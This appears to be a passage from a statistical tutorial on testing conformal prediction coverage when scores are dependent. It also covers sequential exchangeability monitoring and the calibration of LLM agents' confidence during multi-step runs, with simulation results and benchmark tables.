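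Zhai and colleagues checked the test on 10,000 simulated series from each of two models in which calm and volatile periods alternate. Coverage was on target, so a 5% test should reject 5% of the time. With 512 calibration and 512 test scores, the test rejected 10.5% and 12.9% of the time on the two models using the normal cut-off, and 4.8% and 6.2% using the t cut-off. A test that assumed independence rejected 14% and 31% of the time. With 524,288 scores in each window, it still rejected 16% and 32% of the time, because its standard error was too small by the same factor at every sample size.

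### Bad luck or a broken guarantee?

Suppose the team used 2,000 calibration frames and 1,000 test frames. If hits and misses were independent, the standard error would be √(0.09 × (1/2000 + 1/1000)), or 1.16 percentage points. The five-point shortfall would then be 4.3 standard errors, overwhelming evidence of a problem.

Now suppose that misses come in runs averaging 20 frames, as in the two-state Markov chain from earlier. For such a chain, clustering multiplies the variance by 2(1−α)L − 1, where L is the average run length. Here the factor is 2 × 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 35, so the standard error is 6.9 points and the shortfall is only 0.7 standard errors. The 150 misses in the test window amount to seven or eight runs where we would expect five, which is quite ordinary variation.

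The team can't conclude that coverage is fine, though, because with this standard error the test would reject only if measured coverage fell below about 76%. The team would need roughly 15 times as much video, or 30,000 calibration frames and 15,000 test frames, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true coverage of 85%.

The team would also have to estimate the factor of 35. The n^(2/3) rule gives 12 blocks of 158 frames. The estimate would average about 28, because blocks this short cut some runs in two and their spread is measured around their own average. The t cut-off for 12 blocks is 2.3 instead of 1.96, which allows for some of this error. No cut-off corrects for fog that appears in the test video but not in the calibration video.

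### When the series has a long memory

In some series, old shocks fade so slowly that the covariances add up to infinity and σ doesn't exist. Zhai and colleagues study errors that are weighted sums of all past random shocks. The weight on a shock from j steps ago shrinks like j^(−β), so a smaller β means a longer memory.

If β is above 0.75, realized coverage is still normally distributed, as described above, with a spread that shrinks like 1/√n. At 0.75 the spread shrinks slightly more slowly. Below 0.75 it shrinks like n^(1−2β), and the distribution is no longer normal. For β = 0.6, halving the spread takes 32 times as much data, compared with four times for independent scores.

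Dependence between scores can make realized coverage vary widely, even with very large samples. With about a million calibration scores and a million test scores at β = 0.6, realized coverage fell between 84.3% and 94.0% in 95% of simulations. For independent scores, that range would be 89.9% to 90.1%.

A standard error is not enough here, so Zhai and colleagues estimate the whole distribution of realized coverage by a method called block sampling. It repeats the experiment on a small scale within the calibration set:

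1. Pick a short window length b and a starting point. Compute a threshold from b consecutive scores, and measure coverage on the scores that follow, keeping the ratio of calibration to test scores the same as in the real experiment.
2. Repeat this from every possible starting point, and collect the deviations from 1−α.
3. Estimate β from how fast the variance of summed errors grows when the length of the sum doubles.
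4. Use this estimate to shrink the collected deviations to the size expected for the full windows.
5. Reject if the real deviation lies in the outer 5% of the result.

At β = 0.6 with a million scores per window, this test rejected correct coverage 5.7% of the time. Two standard methods for dependent data, a block bootstrap and a variance estimate that includes autocorrelation, rejected it about 44% of the time, and their false alarms became more frequent as the sample grew. Block sampling is less reliable with little data. At 4,096 scores per window, the test rejected correct coverage 13.9% of the time.

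The same paper applies the test to hourly electricity demand in New England, with 2024 for calibration and 2025 for testing. Intervals with a 90% target covered 91.2% of the 8,760 test hours. If the hours were independent, coverage should lie between 89.1% and 90.9%, so 91.2% would suggest that the intervals are too wide. But block sampling gives a range of 84.4% to 93.5% and a p-value of 0.56.

A coverage of 85% would also have fallen within that range, so even a full year of hourly data is weak evidence of whether these intervals are well calibrated. Seasonal changes in the size of the errors may also explain part of the apparent long memory. The theory assumes a stationary series, so it would not strictly apply in that case.

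### Where and how the misses occur

A team with several test recordings can compare coverage between them instead of modelling dependence over time. Suppose the 1,000 test frames come from ten independent recordings of 100 frames each. If coverage is 100% in eight recordings and 25% in the other two, the average is 85%, but its standard error is 10 points. The team should then look at the two bad recordings before changing the threshold. If coverage is instead between 83% and 87% in every recording, the standard error is below one point and the shortfall is real, unless an unlucky calibration set explains it.

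The lengths of miss runs show how strongly misses cluster. Independent misses at a rate of 10% come in runs that average 1.1 frames, so an average of 20 indicates that the usual standard error is unreliable. The average can understate the dependence, because a single hit in the middle of a bad scene splits one long run into two. For braking, the longest runs matter more than the average.

Measuring coverage by position can reveal failures that occur at the same point in every recording, as in the earlier example where all misses fell in the last 100 frames. For an agent, the team can compare coverage at early, middle and late steps. Few runs reach the late steps, so each coverage figure should be reported with its number of runs.

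Finally, the team should report set sizes and the share of sets that are empty or contain every possible answer. Set sizes matter most for methods that adjust the threshold after each outcome, because these methods reach their long-run coverage target on any data.

### Sequential tests of exchangeability

A deployed system needs monitoring as well as a single test. Conformal test martingales monitor whether scores are exchangeable, using the same betting idea as the e-processes described earlier. Each new score gets a p-value, roughly the share of scores so far that are at least as large. If the scores are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The test bets against this, as *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023) explains, and raises an alarm when its capital reaches 1/α, which is 20 times the starting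 capital for a 5% limit on false alarms.

One simple bet multiplies the capital by 0.5/√p, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5 and a p-value of 0.81 cuts it to 56%. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the test can reuse all earlier data at every step without a penalty for repeated testing. However, it must ignore everything except the p-values. According to *Betting on Moments* (2026), a bettor who used the full data sequence and still played fairly under exchangeability could never win or lose anything.

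Exchangeability can fail even when coverage is fine. If three frames in a row have p-values of 0.01 because they show the same difficult scene, the capital grows by a factor of 125 and the alarm sounds. The scores are not exchangeable, but the team already knew that video frames are dependent.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often false alarms occur in a system that forecasts 96 steps ahead and keeps learning from its errors (*The Premise Is the Problem*). Forecasts made one step apart share 95 of their 96 target values, so their scores are strongly correlated. In a simulation without drift, where the scorer knew the true model, a 5% test should raise an alarm in at most three of 60 runs on average. The test raised an alarm in two or three runs when forecasts shared no target values, and in 58 or 59 when the values overlapped.

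On five real series with three forecasting models, the test raised an alarm in all 180 runs. In stretches of matched length, using only every 96th score reduced the alarm rate from about 65% to about 4%. In the simulation, this spacing restores the guarantee if the scorer knows the true model, but it gives no guarantee on real series, where dependence can last longer than 96 steps.

False alarms can do harm if the system reacts to them. In Han and colleagues' system, an alarm reset the forecaster's uncertainty estimate, among other changes. Errors then grew out of control in 60 of 450 runs, most of which included deliberately corrupted data. Without the reset, this happened in one run.

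Continued learning can also prevent a monitor from detecting a real change. After an artificial shift, a related detector raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs when it tracked the errors of the original, frozen model. It raised none when it tracked the errors of the system that kept learning, because that system had already adapted. A team that updates its model should therefore keep a frozen copy running for monitoring.

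For video or agents, a more useful test takes one score from each recording or run, such as the score of a random frame or the largest score. The limit on false alarms then requires only that the recordings or runs be exchangeable, and an alarm suggests that new ones differ from old ones. Tests can also look for clustering itself. *Conformal testing* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, 2021) presents exchangeability tests for sequences of zeros and ones, such as a record of hits and misses, that are designed to detect a specified Markov chain.

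### Testing an agent's confidence during a run

Many agents output a probability of success instead of a prediction set. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* proposes testing these probabilities with the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). At each step, or checkpoint, the agent estimates the probability that the whole task will succeed.

1. Pair each stated probability with the final outcome of its run, 1 for success and 0 for failure.
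2. Sort the pairs from all runs into bins by stated probability, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on.
3. In each bin, take the absolute difference between the average stated probability and the share of pairs that come from successful runs.
4. Average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of pairs.

A score of zero means that the stated probabilities match the success rates in every bin. Longer runs affect the score more because they contribute more pairs, so the paper also reports a version that weights every run equally.

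The researchers tested four models. Two answered 300 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts, in up to six steps per question. The other two carried out the simulated household tasks described earlier, in up to 50 steps per task. The gaps below are the stated probability minus the actual success rate, so a positive gap means overconfidence. For questions, "early" means the first two steps and "late" means the last three. For household tasks, they mean the first ten and the last ten.

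| Model | Task | TC-ECE | Early gap, in points | Late gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Questions | 0.125 | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Questions | 0.248 | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Household | 0.209 | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Household | 0.650 | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four models were far too confident late in a run, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. This is partly because easy tasks finish early. For Qwen2.5-32B, 66% of all runs succeeded, but only 13% of those that reached step six did. An agent still working at step six should therefore lower its estimate of success, and these models didn't lower theirs nearly enough.

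Pooling the steps can hide this pattern. Correcting Qwen2.5-32B's probabilities with a single curve fitted to all steps reduced TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028, but at steps four to six the corrected probabilities were still 26 to 41 points too high. Few runs get that far, so these steps hardly affect the total, even though they are where an operator most needs a warning.

Small groups have large calibration errors by chance, so taking the worst error of any step doesn't solve the problem. In a simulation with the same numbers of runs, the worst step of a perfectly calibrated agent typically had 2.2 times the pooled error. The signed gap at each step requires less data and shows the direction of the error.

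### A baseline that only counts steps

The paper tests whether the stated probabilities contain useful information by comparing them with a logistic regression whose only input is the current step number. One measure is AUROC, the probability that a checkpoint from a successful run gets a higher value than one from a failed run, where 0.5 is chance.

On the household tasks, the step number ranked runs clearly better than the models' stated probabilities did. Its AUROC was 0.755 against 0.533 for Qwen3.5-9B, and 0.768 against 0.293 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's figure is below chance, so trusting its confidence would be worse than ignoring it. On the questions, Gemini's probabilities ranked runs better than the step number did, and for Qwen2.5-32B the difference was too small to be conclusive.

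The baseline must not use a run's total length, because nobody knows it while the agent is working. For Qwen2.5-32B, adding total length raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645, mostly because long runs tend to fail.

A model can also easily have low calibration error when its probabilities don't help distinguish successful runs from failed ones. After correction, Llama's TC-ECE was below 0.001, but its AUROC was 0.498, no better than chance. The correction had moved every stated probability to about 11%, the share of checkpoints that come from successful runs. Evaluators should therefore report the Brier score and a ranking measure such as AUROC along with TC-ECE.

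All checkpoints in a run share one outcome, so error bars should come from resampling whole runs, or whole games if an agent attempts the same game several times. A rule that stops runs when confidence is low removes their later checkpoints from the test data, so the evaluator should switch it off during the test or correct for the missing checkpoints.

### Better confidence without a guarantee

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, try to improve the confidence itself. Their holistic trajectory calibration method computes 48 features from the probabilities the language model assigned to its own words during a run. The features describe how confidence changes from step to step, how stable it is within a step, its behaviour at the first and last steps, and the length of the run. A logistic regression trained on labelled runs converts the features into a probability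 of success.

On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, this cut the ordinary calibration error, computed once per run, to 0.102, compared with 0.454 for the agent's stated confidence. AUROC rose from 0.593 to 0.706. The simple model also did better than neural networks when only 100 to 400 labelled runs were available.

The improvement depends on the new tasks resembling the training tasks. A calibrator trained on simple factual questions had an error of 0.070 on HotpotQA but 0.304 on GPQA. One trained on multiple-choice questions had an error of 0.504 on HLE's exam questions, compared with 0.031 for one trained on HLE itself.

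Zhang and colleagues also trained a general calibrator on seven datasets and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Its calibration error of 0.118 was the lowest of all methods tested. But it only weakly distinguished successful runs from failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.647. Its Brier score was 0.245, while always predicting the true average success rate scores no worse than 0.25 on any dataset.

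The method gives no coverage guarantee, since low average calibration error on past runs doesn't limit the error rate on new ones. A team can add a guarantee by using the confidence as a conformal score, computing the usual 90% threshold from failed runs not used in training, and accepting a new run only if its confidence is above that threshold. If new failed runs are exchangeable with the old ones, the team accepts at most 10% of the new failed runs on average.

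The number of successful runs the team loses then depends on how well the confidence separates them from failed runs. If confidences were normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, an AUROC of 0.647 would mean that only about 23% of successful runs pass.
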